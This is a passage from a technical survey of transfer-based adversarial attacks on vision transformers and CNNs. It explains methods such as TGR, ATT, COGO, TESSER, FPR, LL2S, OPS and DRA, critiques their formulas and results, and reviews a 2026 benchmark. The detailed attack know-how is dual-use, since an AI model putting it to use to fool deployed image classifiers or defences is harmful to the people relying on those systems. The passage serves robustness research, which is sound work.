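and keeps the patch if a random number between 0 and 1 is below α·cₜ − β, where α and β control how many patches survive. With α = 1 and β = 0, a patch with a score of 0.2 has a 60% chance of staying in at step 5 of 10 and a 20% chance at the last step. For a patch with a score of 0.9, the chances are 95% and 90%. Early steps thus update most of the image, and later ones concentrate on the important patches. On average, this selection added about 3.5 points over PatchOut. ATT may also drop more patches. Ming and colleagues matched the total to PatchOut, but they describe 130 as the number of patches that PatchOut drops, whereas it keeps 130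 and drops 66.

Without patch selection, ATT beat TGR by 6.4 points on transformers and 10.5 on the seven CNNs. When both attacks used PatchOut, ATT's lead shrank to 1.4 points on transformers but stayed at 9.4 on ordinary CNNs. So ATT's gentler treatment of large gradients matters mostly for CNN targets. This fits the argument that TGR discards useful features, if CNNs also rely on those features.

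The ablation by module is less informative. Editing only the MLP gradient appears to raise success on transformers from 49.9% to 67.8%, compared with about one point in TGR's ablation. But the 49.9% baseline is MI-FGSM without patch selection, while the bottom row is the complete attack with it. If the rows in between also include patch selection, the gains credited to single modules are too large.

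### Virtual Dense Connection

In *Improving the Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers with Virtual Dense Connection*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) scaled down the gradient of each component of a ViT in turn and found that the skip connections affected transfer most. They took this as a sign that gradients from deeper blocks help transfer. Their method therefore adds connections that send the gradients of deeper attention maps and MLPs back to earlier blocks, whereas TGR and ATT remove or shrink parts of the gradient.

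These connections are "virtual" because they leave the forward pass unchanged. A general way to build one is to add a term w − w̄ to a layer's output, where w̄ is a copy of w that the backward pass treats as a constant. The term is always zero, but its derivative is that of w, so gradient flows through it.

The method improved on earlier attacks by 8.2 points between ViTs and by 7.2 points from ViTs to CNNs. Few other attacks here gain nearly equally on both families, and this would fit the finding on ResNets that gradients along skip connections are less specific to the surrogate.

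### Shared frequencies in COGO

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces COGO, one of two attacks from that year that combine gradient editing with changes to the image's frequencies. COGO is based on the premise that ViTs trained on the same data rely on the same low and middle frequencies but respond differently to high ones. It strengthens what the models share and suppresses what is specific to the surrogate.

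For the shared part, COGO converts the noisy image into frequency components and multiplies each by 1 + E, where E is the component's relative strength. This boosts low frequencies, where natural images have most of their energy. COGO then applies the mask from HFA, which reduces low frequencies. If E ranges from 0 to 1, the strongest low-frequency component ends up at about 2 × ¼ = ½ of its original size, while a weak high-frequency one stays near its original size. COGO therefore still gives more weight to high frequencies, but less so than HFA.

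For the suppression, COGO edits the gradient in the QKV layer, and the rule depends on the surrogate's design. For models built for efficiency, such as Visformer, it looks for pairs of channels with strongly related gradients and scales those channels down, to no less than a tenth. For models that gain accuracy from extra tokens, such as DeiT's distillation token, it multiplies the extra tokens' gradient by

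c = sigmoid(‖G_extra‖ / ‖G_main‖)

The ratio of the two gradient sizes cannot be negative, so c is never below 0.5, and c rises towards 1 as the extra tokens' gradient grows. The rule therefore suppresses that gradient least where it dominates, which contradicts the rationale.

Gao and colleagues tested COGO at ε = 8, half the usual budget, with Visformer-S, DeiT-B, CaiT-S/24 and ViT-B/16 as surrogates. COGO beat GNS-HFA by 7.2 points on transformers. On CNNs, they report a gain of 2.3 points in the text, but the results in their table average 3.2. COGO beat ATT by 10.1 points on transformers and 10.5 on CNNs. The frequency step alone raised success by about 26 points on both transformers and ordinary CNNs, and gradient suppression alone raised it by about 15. Adding suppression to the frequency step gained only 5.4 points on transformers and 7.6 on CNNs, so most of COGO's strength comes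 from the frequency step, which changes the image.

### Token scaling and blur in TESSER

*TESSER* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) uses frequencies in the opposite way to HFA. At every step, it blurs the perturbed image with a Gaussian filter 3 pixels wide before the surrogate processes it. If the gradient also flows back through the blur, as the description suggests, it is blurred too, and TESSER resembles TI with a much smaller filter.

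Like ATT, TESSER weakens the gradient in every module and cuts the attention gradient in deep layers. It then scales each token's gradient by its importance, which it estimates from the length of the token's vector. With α̂ᵢ as that length, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the factor for token i is

sᵢ = 0.5 + λ(1 − α̂ᵢ)

Guesmi and Shafique say that this scaling favours important tokens and suppresses the background, but the formula as printed does the reverse. With λ = 0.4, the longest token gets a factor of 0.5 and the shortest 0.9. Their proof that the scaling aligns the surrogate's gradient with the target's also assumes that important tokens get the larger factors. Either the formula contains a misprint or the good results do not support the explanation.

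The evidence is clearest for the blur. When Guesmi and Shafique raised its width σ from 0.5 to 0.8 with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, attack success rose from 58.8% to 61.8% on ordinary CNNs and from 46.6% to 52.3% on adversarially trained ones, but fell from 83.2% to 81.2% on transformers. With Visformer-S as the surrogate, all three success rates rose. The blur also cut the share of high-frequency energy in the perturbations from over half to about 46%. Guesmi and Shafique did not report success rates without any blur, so its total contribution is unknown. The difference between the starting and final rows of the module ablation does not measure the method's effect, because the starting row covers only ViT-B/16 and the final row averages four surrogates.

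TESSER's abstract reports gains over ATT of 7.2 points on ViTs and 10.9 points on CNNs. Its average success rate of 86.9% on transformers includes the surrogate, which the attack always fools, but ATT's average excludes it. On the other seven transformers, TESSER averaged 85.0% and ATT 80.4%, a gain of 4.6 points. On ordinary CNNs, the gain was 6.8 points.

### Gains on transformers and on CNNs

The next table gives each attack's average lead, in percentage points, over the earlier attack it most directly builds on or competes with. The averages come from the papers' full results and leave out attacks on the surrogate itself. All use ε = 16 except COGO's.

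| Attack | Compared with | Transformers | Ordinary CNNs | Adversarially trained CNNs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TGR | PNA | 8.8 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| GNS-HFA | TGR | 11.1 | 15.3 | 27.2 |
| ATT | TGR | 6.4 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| COGO | GNS-HFA | 7.2 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| TESSER | ATT | 4.6 | 6.8 | 9.7 |

TGR, Virtual Dense Connection and COGO gained less on ordinary CNNs than on transformers, by 1.5, 1 and 3.7 points respectively. The other three attacks gained more on CNNs, perhaps partly because they had little room to improve on some transformers. With CaiT-S/24 as the surrogate, the earlier TGR already fooled DeiT-B and ConViT-B about 98% of the time. The blur in TESSER and the varied frequencies in GNS-HFA also appear to help mainly against CNNs.

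The attacks still succeed less often on CNNs than on transformers. Over the four surrogates that TGR, ATT and TESSER share, the gap in success rate between transformers and ordinary CNNs was 13 percentage points for MI-FGSM, 16 for PNA, 17 for TGR, 13 for ATT and 11 for TESSER. The first attacks to edit the gradient inside the ViT raised success on both families but widened the gap slightly, and only later attacks brought it below the MI-FGSM level.

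Small differences between the results in these papers mean little. TESSER's results for older attacks match those in the ATT paper to the decimal, so Guesmi and Shafique probably copied them, although they drew their own random sample of images. Zhu and colleagues did rerun TGR from ViT-B/16 and got 55.4% on Inception-v3, where Zhang and colleagues had reported 47.5%. When Wang and colleagues ran TGR and ATT under identical conditions in 2026, ATT led by about two points on average.

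## Changing the surrogate's forward pass

PNA and most later attacks on transformers change only the surrogate's backward pass. Other attacks change the forward pass, which alters the surrogate's predictions. The attacker then gets the gradient by ordinary backpropagation through the altered model.

### A classifier after every block

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, started from a puzzle about model size. DeiT-T and DeiT-B share a design, but DeiT-T has 5 million weights and DeiT-B has 86 million. If larger models learn richer features, examples made on DeiT-B should transfer better. With MI-FGSM they transferred slightly worse to ResNet-152 and clearly worse to ViT-L:

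| Surrogate and attack | ViT-L | ResNet-152 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-T, MI-FGSM | 63.84 | 45.56 |
| DeiT-B, MI-FGSM | 57.48 | 44.66 |
| DeiT-B, MI-FGSM with Self-Ensemble and Token Refinement | 81.28 | 70.18 |

The last row shows the effect of their two changes to the surrogate. An ordinary attack takes its gradient from one prediction, which the classifier makes from the class token after the last block. But a DeiT has a class token after every block, always of the same length, so the same classifier can read all of them. Self-Ensemble attacks all twelve predictions at once:

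Σₖ J(h(cₖ), y),  k = 1, …, 12

Here cₖ is the class token after block k and h is the shared classifier. The first block influences all twelve predictions and the last block influences only one, so the gradient depends more on the early blocks than it does in an ordinary attack.

However, the model learned h only for the final class token. An early class token may hold useful information in a form that h cannot use, and if h predicts poorly, the gradient of that prediction is a poor guide for the attack. Token Refinement therefore puts a small module between each block and the classifier to combine the class token with the structural information in the patch tokens. Naseer and colleagues trained the module for one epoch on the ImageNet training set.

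They conclude that the low transfer from large ViTs is "only due to" attacks that fail to use what the model has learned. The 24-point gain on ViT-L is good evidence that DeiT-B has features that other models share, since no attack could transfer that well without them. But the low transfer is also consistent with the overfitting explanation, because Demontis and colleagues found that complex surrogates have more irregular losses and typically transfer worse.

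The word "only" is too strong, though. The refined surrogate has extra weights fitted to 1.3 million labelled images, so part of the gain may come from a better surrogate rather than a better attack on the same one. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, Self-Ensemble without refinement beat BIM by 6 points against transformers and by less than 1 point against ordinary CNNs, although some of their surrogates were poorly suited to it. The gap between the two targets also barely narrowed, with ViT-L 13 points easier to fool than ResNet-152 before the changes and 11 points easier after them.

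Token Refinement also requires more than white-box access to a surrogate. The attacker needs the training images, or something close to them, and a training run for each surrogate. This is easy for ImageNet, whose data are public, but may be impossible for a classifier trained on private data.

For transformers with few or no class tokens, Naseer and colleagues suggest using the average of the patch tokens instead. Swin classifies from an average of all its tokens, but their dimension increases from stage to stage, so the final classifier can't be applied to tokens from earlier stages without an extra layer.

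### Diversified attention maps

Forward Propagation Refinement (FPR), from Ren and colleagues, needs no training. They first tested whether a ViT's attention is redundant for the purpose of an attack, by dropping attention blocks at random while making the examples. Dropping a few improved transfer over plain MI-FGSM and dropping many harmed it. Since removing a block discards everything it computed, they replaced removal with random reweighting, which they call Attention Map Diversification (AMD):

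A′ = softmax(A ⊙ M)

A is the usual matrix of attention weights, and the entries of M are random numbers between 1 − d and 1 + d. For ViT-B, d = 25, so the entries of M run from −24 to 26.

This seems to be more than the moderate change that Ren and colleagues describe. A row of A has 197 weights that sum to one, so a typical weight is about 0.005. Multiplying it by M gives a value between −0.12 and 0.13, and after the second softmax nearly all such tokens have about the same weight. If a strong weight of 0.4 is multiplied by an entry of 15, the product is 6 and the new weight is about 0.67. If the entry is −15, the weight falls to almost zero. AMD thus strengthens or cuts the strong links at random. When Ren and colleagues applied it to all twelve blocks of ViT-B, success fell to 47.0% on CNNs and 34.1% on transformers, both below plain MI-FGSM, so they use it in only five blocks.

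They also argue that AMD weakens the attention gradient, which PNA removes entirely. The derivative of a softmax output A′ with respect to its own input is A′(1 − A′), which is close to zero when A′ is near 0 or 1. A large d pushes the weights towards these extremes by a different amount in each row, so the gradient shrinks unevenly and at random.

This derivation stops at the product A ⊙ M. Going back one more step, to A, multiplies the derivative by the entry of M. For a typical weak link the result is around 0.005 × 12.5 = 0.06, so the gradient shrinks. For the strengthened link in the example it is 0.67 × 0.33 × 15 = 3.3, so the gradient grows. AMD therefore weakens the attention gradient on most links but not all. This may be why it transferred so much better than PNA while leaving more of that gradient in place.

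### Momentum for token embeddings

The other half of FPR, Momentum Token Embedding (MTE), mixes the surrogate's current internal state with its state at earlier steps of the attack. If Eₜ is the output of an attention module or an MLP at step t, the surrogate passes on

Êₜ = η · Êₜ₋₁ + s · Eₜ

with s = 0.8 and η = 0.3 for ViT-B. An output of 1.0 at the first step and 0.5 at the second becomes 0.8 and then 0.3 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.64. Ren and colleagues reason that an attack soon gets close to a local peak of the loss, where the embeddings contain errors specific to the surrogate, and that averaging over steps dilutes them. They borrowed the idea from a training method that keeps a moving average of a model's weights to cope with noisy data.

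MTE may help for a simpler reason. If the earlier embeddings enter as stored constants, the gradient through each module shrinks by the factor s, while the gradient through the skip connection does not. The Skip Gradient Method does the same with γ = 0.8. An experiment that shrank only the gradient and kept the embeddings unchanged would distinguish the two explanations, but Ren and colleagues do not report one.

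The FPR paper tests the parts of its method with ViT-B as the surrogate and six other transformers and six CNNs as targets, using momentum in every attack. GNS is the half of GNS-HFA that modifies gradients.

| Attack | Transformers | CNNs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MI-FGSM | 51.6 | 50.2 |
| Dropout of attention maps | 55.8 | 58.9 |
| GNS | 80.0 | 74.6 |
| TGR | 77.6 | 76.2 |
| MTE | 78.4 | 79.6 |
| AMD | 82.1 | 78.4 |
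| FPR (AMD and MTE) | 84.7 | 83.8 |

Each half gains 27 to 31 points alone, but together they gain only about 33, so they seem to correct largely the same weakness. Dropout did far worse than AMD when applied to the same five blocks.

### The choice of blocks

FPR had the highest average success on unseen targets for all four surrogates that Ren and colleagues tried, but its lead depends on which blocks AMD changes. The researchers chose the blocks for each surrogate by trying different sets and comparing success on the targets, and they also reported results for the same number of blocks chosen at random. The table compares both versions with the gradient-editing attack that did best on each surrogate. Each cell gives the success rate on transformers, then on CNNs.

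| Surrogate | Best gradient-editing attack | FPR, tuned blocks | FPR, random blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | 80.0 / 74.6 (GNS) | 84.7 / 83.8 | 67.7 / 70.7 |
| CaiT-S | 87.1 / 83.5 (GNS) | 90.3 / 85.8 | 84.8 / 80.2 |
| PiT-T | 57.4 / 77.4 (TGR) | 64.7 / 82.4 | 55.0 / 76.0 |
| DeiT-B | 89.9 / 84.2 (TGR) | 92.2 / 87.9 | 89.3 / 85.9 |

With blocks chosen at random, FPR did worse than the older attacks on three of the four surrogates and about the same on DeiT-B. An attacker who cannot test against the target would have to tune the choice of blocks on other models. That choice may well transfer, since one set of blocks worked for all the targets of a given surrogate, but Ren and colleagues did not check this by tuning on one group of models and testing on another.

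PiT-T also reverses the usual family pattern. Its examples fooled CNNs far more often than transformers, even with plain MI-FGSM (62.6% against 47.1%).

Ren and colleagues added FPR to four attacks that average the gradients of five altered copies of the image. Variance tuning with FPR reached 84.0% on transformers and 81.7% on CNNs, slightly less than FPR alone. BSR with FPR reached 84.8% on transformers and 89.9% on CNNs, which is 6 points better than FPR alone on CNNs but no better on transformers. FPR seems to make gradient smoothing unnecessary, while varying the images still helps when the target is a CNN.

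### The computation-redundancy attack

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, take the redundancy argument further. They found that a ViT's accuracy on ImageNet hardly changes after the random removal of up to half of its tokens or attention weights, and that it also tolerates the loss of 30% to 50% of its heads or MLP units. If the model can classify images in many slightly different ways, an attack can make the perturbation work across all of them. Wang and colleagues call the attack LL2S in their benchmark. It has five operations:

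- **Attention sparsity.** The attack multiplies a random share of the attention scores by zero before the softmax. As printed, this does not delete a link, because a score of zero still gets some weight. With scores of 2 and −1, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05; masking the second score raises its weight to 0.12.
- **Head permutation.** It shuffles the attention weights among the heads of a layer but leaves the values in place, so that one head's weights average another head's content.
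- **Clean tokens.** At each block it adds some tokens from the unperturbed image to the sequence, as an anchor for the perturbed ones.
- **Ghost mixture-of-experts.** A mixture-of-experts layer combines several subnetworks. Here the "experts" are copies of the same MLP with different units switched off at random, and the attack averages the outputs of a random number of them.
- **Robust tokens.** It appends extra tokens to the input and trains them so that the surrogate resists adversarial examples, then attacks the more robust surrogate. Training a few hundred tokens is much cheaper than adversarially training the whole model.

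Liu and colleagues tested each operation alone, with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. Most worked best at intermediate settings. As the share of masked attention scores increased to 40%, attack success on the surrogate stayed high, while success on other models rose and then fell, with a peak that differed by target. Clean tokens helped most at moderate ratios. Ghost experts worked best with 30% of the units switched off, and adding experts always helped, up to the maximum of five.

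Robust tokens behaved less smoothly. Dynamic tokens are trained separately for each image, while global tokens are trained once on a small set of images. The table shows average success over eight models, including the surrogate. MI-FGSM alone reached 54.09%.

| Number of tokens | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic | 52.89 | 58.45 | 62.68 | 63.29 | 66.68 | 68.33 |
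| Global | 28.45 | 21.88 | 27.03 | 50.58 | 66.40 | 69.76 |

With up to 100 global tokens, the attack did worse than with none, and with 10 or 20 its success rate fell by more than half. Liu and colleagues do not explain the drop. The gain at 400 tokens is consistent with Awad and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained surrogates produce more transferable examples.

The full attack learns which operations to use in each block. It keeps a probability for each pair of block and operation, and samples several operations per block at every step. It updates the probabilities with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes a sampled choice more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. The reward is the loss of the altered surrogate, so the method favours operations that make the surrogate easy to fool, which may not be the ones that transfer best. Liu and colleagues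 did not remove the operations one at a time from the full attack, so it is impossible to say how much each one, or the learned choice, contributes to the result.

That result is strong. The next table compares LL2S with momentum and with PGN, the flat-maximum attack that works on any surrogate. It gives success rates averaged over three transformers and four CNNs, excluding the surrogate's own. PGN was the best competing attack in these tests.

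| Surrogate | MI-FGSM, transformers | PGN, transformers | LL2S, transformers | MI-FGSM, CNNs | PGN, CNNs | LL2S, CNNs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | 45.8 | 77.0 | 85.3 | 49.5 | 73.3 | 84.8 |
| PiT-B | 39.7 | 75.2 | 86.4 | 48.3 | 75.1 | 88.1 |
| Swin-T | 27.5 | 82.7 | 88.7 | 39.6 | 83.7 | 89.1 |

LL2S succeeded about equally often against both families, but PGN's success rates were nearly as even. Momentum alone did better against the CNNs than against the transformers for all three surrogates, so these targets did not show the usual gap for LL2S to close. Swin-T has no class token and a fixed input size, so Liu and colleagues inserted the robust tokens directly into its attention layers. LL2S therefore works on designs that Self-Ensemble does not suit, though only after some adaptation.

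With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, PGN beat the transformer-specific attacks TGR, GNS and FPR by 9 to 16 points on the overall average, without using anything about attention. However, PGN computes extra gradients at every step and the other three do not, so the comparison does not show that it is better at equal compute.

FPR scored much lower in the same tests than Ren and colleagues reported. The two papers share four unseen targets for ViT-B: PiT-B, Visformer-S, Swin-T and VGG-16. Their MI-FGSM results on these targets agree to within about a point, but FPR scored 17 to 21 points lower in the tests by Liu and colleagues and fell behind TGR (65.6% against 68.4% on average). TGR scored only 5 to 8 points lower than in the earlier paper. Different settings are a likely cause, because FPR depends heavily on its choice of blocks.

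### One model as an ensemble, and the cost

Attacking several models together is an older way to avoid overfitting to any one of them. The attacker raises the average loss

(1/K) · Σₖ J(fₖ(x′), y)

over K surrogates. Self-Ensemble has the same form, with fₖ as the prediction after block k. FPR and LL2S instead draw a new random variant of one model at each step, and momentum adds up the gradients of the ten variants. Ren and colleagues describe the random attention maps as a simulation of unknown models.

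Variants of one model share their weights, so they probably have more quirks in common than separately trained models do. Ghost Networks, an earlier attack, applies dropout to a single network and perturbs its skip connections. Wang and colleagues attribute its weak results to limited diversity. Altering a model can be combined with using an ensemble, as in *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which alters each member of an ensemble of ViTs. The ensemble analogy does not explain every method that works, because MTE involves no randomness and gained about as much as AMD.

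Running one model takes less compute than running several, but the savings vary by method. Self-Ensemble needs one forward and one backward pass per step, plus twelve passes through a small classifier. Token Refinement adds a training epoch of 1.3 million images, about 130 times as many image passes as a ten-step attack on 1,000 images, though this training happens only once per surrogate. FPR also needs one gradient per step, but it has to store the outputs of 24 modules for each image, which for ViT-B is 3.6 million numbers, or about 15 megabytes. Its search for good blocks takes additional compute outside the attack itself.

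LL2S requires the most computation of the three. Masking scores and permuting heads add almost none, but 400 robust tokens lengthen the sequence from 197 tokens to 597, which requires nine times as many attention scores and three times as much work in each MLP. With up to five ghost experts, each MLP also runs three times on average. Using both in every block would take up to about nine times the computation of an ordinary step, not counting the clean tokens or the training of the robust ones. This is still less than BSR, which computes 20 gradients per step.

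## A common benchmark of transfer attacks

Most of the success rates above come from researchers who chose their own images, targets and competing attacks. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues sorted more than a hundred transfer attacks into categories and tested them under the same conditions.

### Settings and targets

The benchmark uses 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of ε = 16 and ten steps of size 1.6. Attacks without their own update rule run on top of MI-FGSM, so the input transformations use momentum here, unlike in the comparison by Wei and colleagues.

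Each attack faced 13 targets. Four are CNNs (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four are transformers or close relatives (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The other five are defences:

- AT, an adversarially trained network.
- HGD, which puts a trained denoiser in front of the classifier.
- Randomised smoothing (RS), which classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes the most frequent label.
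- NRP, which uses a separate network to clean the image.
- DiffPure, which cleans the image with a diffusion model.

### Results from a ResNet-50 surrogate

The table gives success rates in percent for attacks on ResNet-50. The last two columns are averages over the four transformer-type targets and over the three CNNs other than ResNet-50.

| Attack | ViT | Four transformers | Three CNNs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
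| MI-FGSM | 14.5 | 22.8 | 49.6 |
| TI | 15.3 | 18.5 | 47.9 |
| DI | 27.5 | 40.5 | 64.8 |
| Variance tuning | 31.9 | 46.7 | 65.0 |
| BSR | 54.3 | 77.1 | 94.4 |
| MEF | 68.4 | 81.6 | 93.6 |
| DRA | 75.3 | 82.0 | 96.5 |
| OPS | 90.6 | 94.8 | 98.7 |

For every attack in the table, ViT was the hardest of the eight undefended models to fool. Once an attack's results on CNNs came near the maximum, they were a poor guide to its results on ViT. For example, BSR did slightly better than MEF against the CNNs but 14 points worse against ViT.

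TI's blur raised attack success against ViT by only 0.8 points over MI-FGSM and lowered it against the other three transformers. Earlier results on TI were mixed, and the benchmark is further evidence against the idea that removing high frequencies from a CNN's gradient is enough to fool transformers.

Wang and colleagues also found that several newer attacks do not beat older ones. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks they list after variance tuning (2021), ten had a lower average success rate over all 13 targets. For example, AdaMSI-FGM (2024) averaged 39.9%, against 52.7% for variance tuning. The comparison slightly favors variance tuning, which computes 21 gradients per step, while some of the newer attacks compute only one. But AI-FGTM (2022), which also computes only one, averaged 36.3%, less than plain MI-FGSM (38.3%). Among the attacks that change the input, several that use many altered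 copies of the image did worse than DEM, a 2020 attack that averages the gradients of several versions of DI.

Momentum integrated gradients (MIG), an attack designed to transfer between CNNs and ViTs, fooled ViT 24.8% of the time. DI, which was not designed for this, fooled it slightly more often.

Attacking four CNNs together helped less than improving the attack on one. The basic ensemble attack, with ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as surrogates, fooled ViT 32.2% of the time. This was more than twice MI-FGSM's rate from ResNet-50 alone but well below BSR's. Five of the more elaborate ensemble methods scored between 23.9% and 33.0%. The best ensemble method, More Bayesian Attack (MBA), reached 53.7% by fine-tuning the surrogate once and then sampling many versions of it.

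### MEF, DRA and OPS

**MEF** searches for wide regions of high loss. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) describes such a region as having a high average loss and a low standard deviation among nearby points. Suppose the losses at four points around one candidate image are 10, 10, 1 and 1, and the losses around another are all 5. The first has the higher average (5.5), but its standard deviation is 4.5. If the attack subtracts the standard deviation from the average, the first candidate scores 1 and the second scores 5.

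MEF reaches this goal indirectly, by sampling points around the current image, searching a small region around each for a place where the loss is low, and then changing the image to raise the loss at those places. An image scores badly if the loss drops sharply somewhere nearby, even if the loss is high in most of its surroundings.

**DRA**, the Distribution-Relevant Attack, retrains the surrogate. In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) assume that models classify images well if the images resemble the training data and badly otherwise. Moving an image away from the distribution of its class should therefore fool many models, whatever their design.

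The direction to move in is the opposite of ∇ₓ log p(x | y), the gradient that makes an image x more typical of class y. An ordinary classifier does not provide this gradient. It estimates p(y | x), the probability of the class given the image, and Bayes' rule relates the two:

∇ₓ log p(x | y) = ∇ₓ log p(y | x) + ∇ₓ log p(x)

The last term measures how typical the image is, regardless of class. A classifier does not need this term, so even a perfect classifier would give the attacker only the first term. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate on its usual classification loss plus a penalty on the distance between the surrogate's gradient and an estimate of the data distribution's gradient. The estimation method comes from generative models that learn the gradient of a distribution without learning the distribution itself. After fine-tuning, an ordinary attack on the surrogate also makes the image less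 typical in general.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues checked the result with a standard score for detecting images unlike the training data. On both ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, DRA's examples were further from the training distribution than PGD's. This confirms that the method works as intended, but not that leaving the distribution makes the examples transfer. Fine-tuning could also have given the surrogate smoother gradients or features that more models share. DRA had the highest success rate in the benchmark against the adversarially trained network (70.8%) and randomised smoothing (85.7%), which fits any of these explanations.

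DRA requires training images and a training run for each surrogate. After that, generating each adversarial example should take about as much compute as with MI-FGSM, because only the surrogate has changed.

**OPS**, or Operator-Perturbation-based Stochastic optimisation, spends its computation on each image instead. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, treat the surrogate f with a transformation in front of it as a new model, f(op(x + δ)). Here op is an image transformation and δ is random noise. At every step, OPS works as follows:

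1. It computes the gradient at the current image.
2. It draws Nₑ noise patterns, with limits ranging from half the budget to three times the budget.
3. For each pattern, it draws Nₚ transformations. Each is a chain of one to four basic operations, which include common data augmentations, the scaling from SI and the resizing and padding from DI.
4. It averages all the gradients, adds momentum and takes an ordinary step.

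Over T steps, this takes T · (Nₚ · Nₑ + 1) gradients. Guo and colleagues tested three settings with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a ViT as one of the targets:

| Nₚ and Nₑ | Gradients per step | Gradients per image | Success on ViT (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 26 | 260 | 58.7 |
| 10 | 101 | 1,010 | 71.2 |
| 30 | 901 | 9,010 | 76.3 |

MI-FGSM needs ten gradients per image. The last row of the table uses nine times as many gradients as the middle one and gains only five points. The setting with the fewest gradients uses 26 per step, close to BSR's 20, and fooled the ViT 58.7% of the time, compared with 41.1% for BSR in the same tests. So the advantage of OPS does not come only from using more gradients. But with very few samples, OPS did worse than DI and DEM at a similar running time. Guo and colleagues explain that most of its transformations are less effective than DI's, and a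 small sample may contain none of DI's.

Wang and colleagues leave the settings of each attack to their published code, so it is unclear how many gradients per image OPS used to reach 90.6%. If they used one of the three settings above, the number is between 260 and 9,010.

The theory behind OPS is weaker than its results. Guo and colleagues argue that the target lies in a neighbourhood of the surrogate, so an attack that works on many neighbours should work on the target. They define the distance between two models as the difference between their average losses on clean images. By this measure any two accurate models are close, even if they make different mistakes or have unrelated gradients. The claim that the target is near the surrogate is therefore true almost by definition, and it doesn't show that a ResNet-50 with transformed inputs resembles a ViT in the ways that matter for transfer.

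### Results from a ViT surrogate

The benchmark also includes attacks designed for transformers, which use a ViT as the surrogate. The averages cover all four CNNs and the three transformer-type targets other than the surrogate.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Four CNNs | Three transformers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dual attack | 47.3 | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| Virtual Dense Connection | 51.6 | 63.9 | 68.7 |
| TGR | 57.9 | 68.9 | 68.5 |
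| Self-Ensemble with Token Refinement | 48.9 | 69.2 | 53.1 |
| ATT | 61.1 | 70.1 | 75.0 |
| FPR | 56.6 | 73.1 | 64.2 |
| LL2S | 76.8 | 84.3 | 85.8 |

The gap between the two families is small or absent in this benchmark, whereas the paper that introduced TGR reported a 17-point gap for it. The choice of target models probably explains much of the difference. The benchmark leaves out DeiT and CaiT, which are close relatives of ViT and easy to fool with adversarial examples made on it. Its CNNs include VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, which were easier to fool than ResNet-50 under every attack in the table.

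FPR did better than TGR on CNNs here but worse on the other transformers. This benchmark and the tests by Liu and colleagues are both independent of the paper that introduced FPR, and neither found the clear lead reported there.

The benchmark doesn't include plain MI-FGSM for the ViT surrogate, so it doesn't show how much the dual attack improves on momentum alone. Results from Liu and colleagues can serve as a rough substitute, since their LL2S results from ViT-B/16 are within a percentage point of the benchmark's. In their tests, MI-FGSM succeeded 49.5% of the time against four CNNs and 45.8% against three transformers. If these baselines carry over to the benchmark, the dual attack gained about 9 points against CNNs and 14 against transformers, while LL2S gained about 35 and 40.

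### The same attack in both directions

In the two tables above, OPS from ResNet-50 fooled ViT 90.6% of the time, while LL2S from ViT fooled ResNet-50 only 76.8% of the time. This suggests that the old asymmetry has reversed, but the two results differ in attack as well as surrogate, and Wang and colleagues did not run OPS on a ViT. Among attacks that compute one gradient per step, transfer is still stronger from ViT to ResNet-50. The dual attack and TGR reached 47.3% and 57.9% in that direction, while DI and the Skip Gradient Method reached 27.5% and 18.9% from ResNet-50 to ViT.

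An older study ran the same attacks in both directions. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, tested 12 attacks on 18 models. These included CNNs, transformers, spiking networks (whose units send discrete pulses) and dynamic networks, which process only parts of an image when that is enough. They ran PGD for 40 steps at ε = 16, on 5,000 images that all seven of their surrogates classified correctly. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 were both among the surrogates, so errors on clean images cannot inflate the rates for this pair:

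| Attack | ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| TI | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Variance tuning | 5.3 | 14.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 6.2 | 21.6 |
| DI | 7.1 | 36.7 |

Examples transferred about three to five times as often from the ViT to the CNN as from the CNN to the ViT. This is the cleanest measurement of the asymmetry for a single pair of models, though the two may still have differed in their training data.

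Yu and colleagues also include a baseline that the 2026 benchmark lacks. With momentum, PNA raised the average success of ViT-B/16's examples on four CNNs from 24.5% to 31.0%. DI reached 36.5% without PNA and 50.9% with it, so varying the input and skipping the attention gradient seem to correct different weaknesses. The paper's claim that PNA and Self-Ensemble improve transfer to all targets is slightly too strong, because on Swin-B, Self-Ensemble lowered PGD's success from 14.0% to 9.6% and PNA lowered MI-FGSM's from 18.7% to 18.3%.

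The ranking of attacks also changed with the target. When the examples were crafted on ResNet-50, LinBP did better than the Skip Gradient Method against CNNs but worse against ViTs. The 2026 benchmark partly reproduced this. LinBP did better on VGG-16 (87.7% vs. 73.2%), the Skip Gradient Method did better on PiT (33.5% vs. 22.7%), and the two tied on ViT.

Yu and colleagues concluded that tests on CNNs alone had led researchers to overestimate transfer, and they proposed three stricter scores:

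- The success rate against a single target that averages the outputs of all 18 models.
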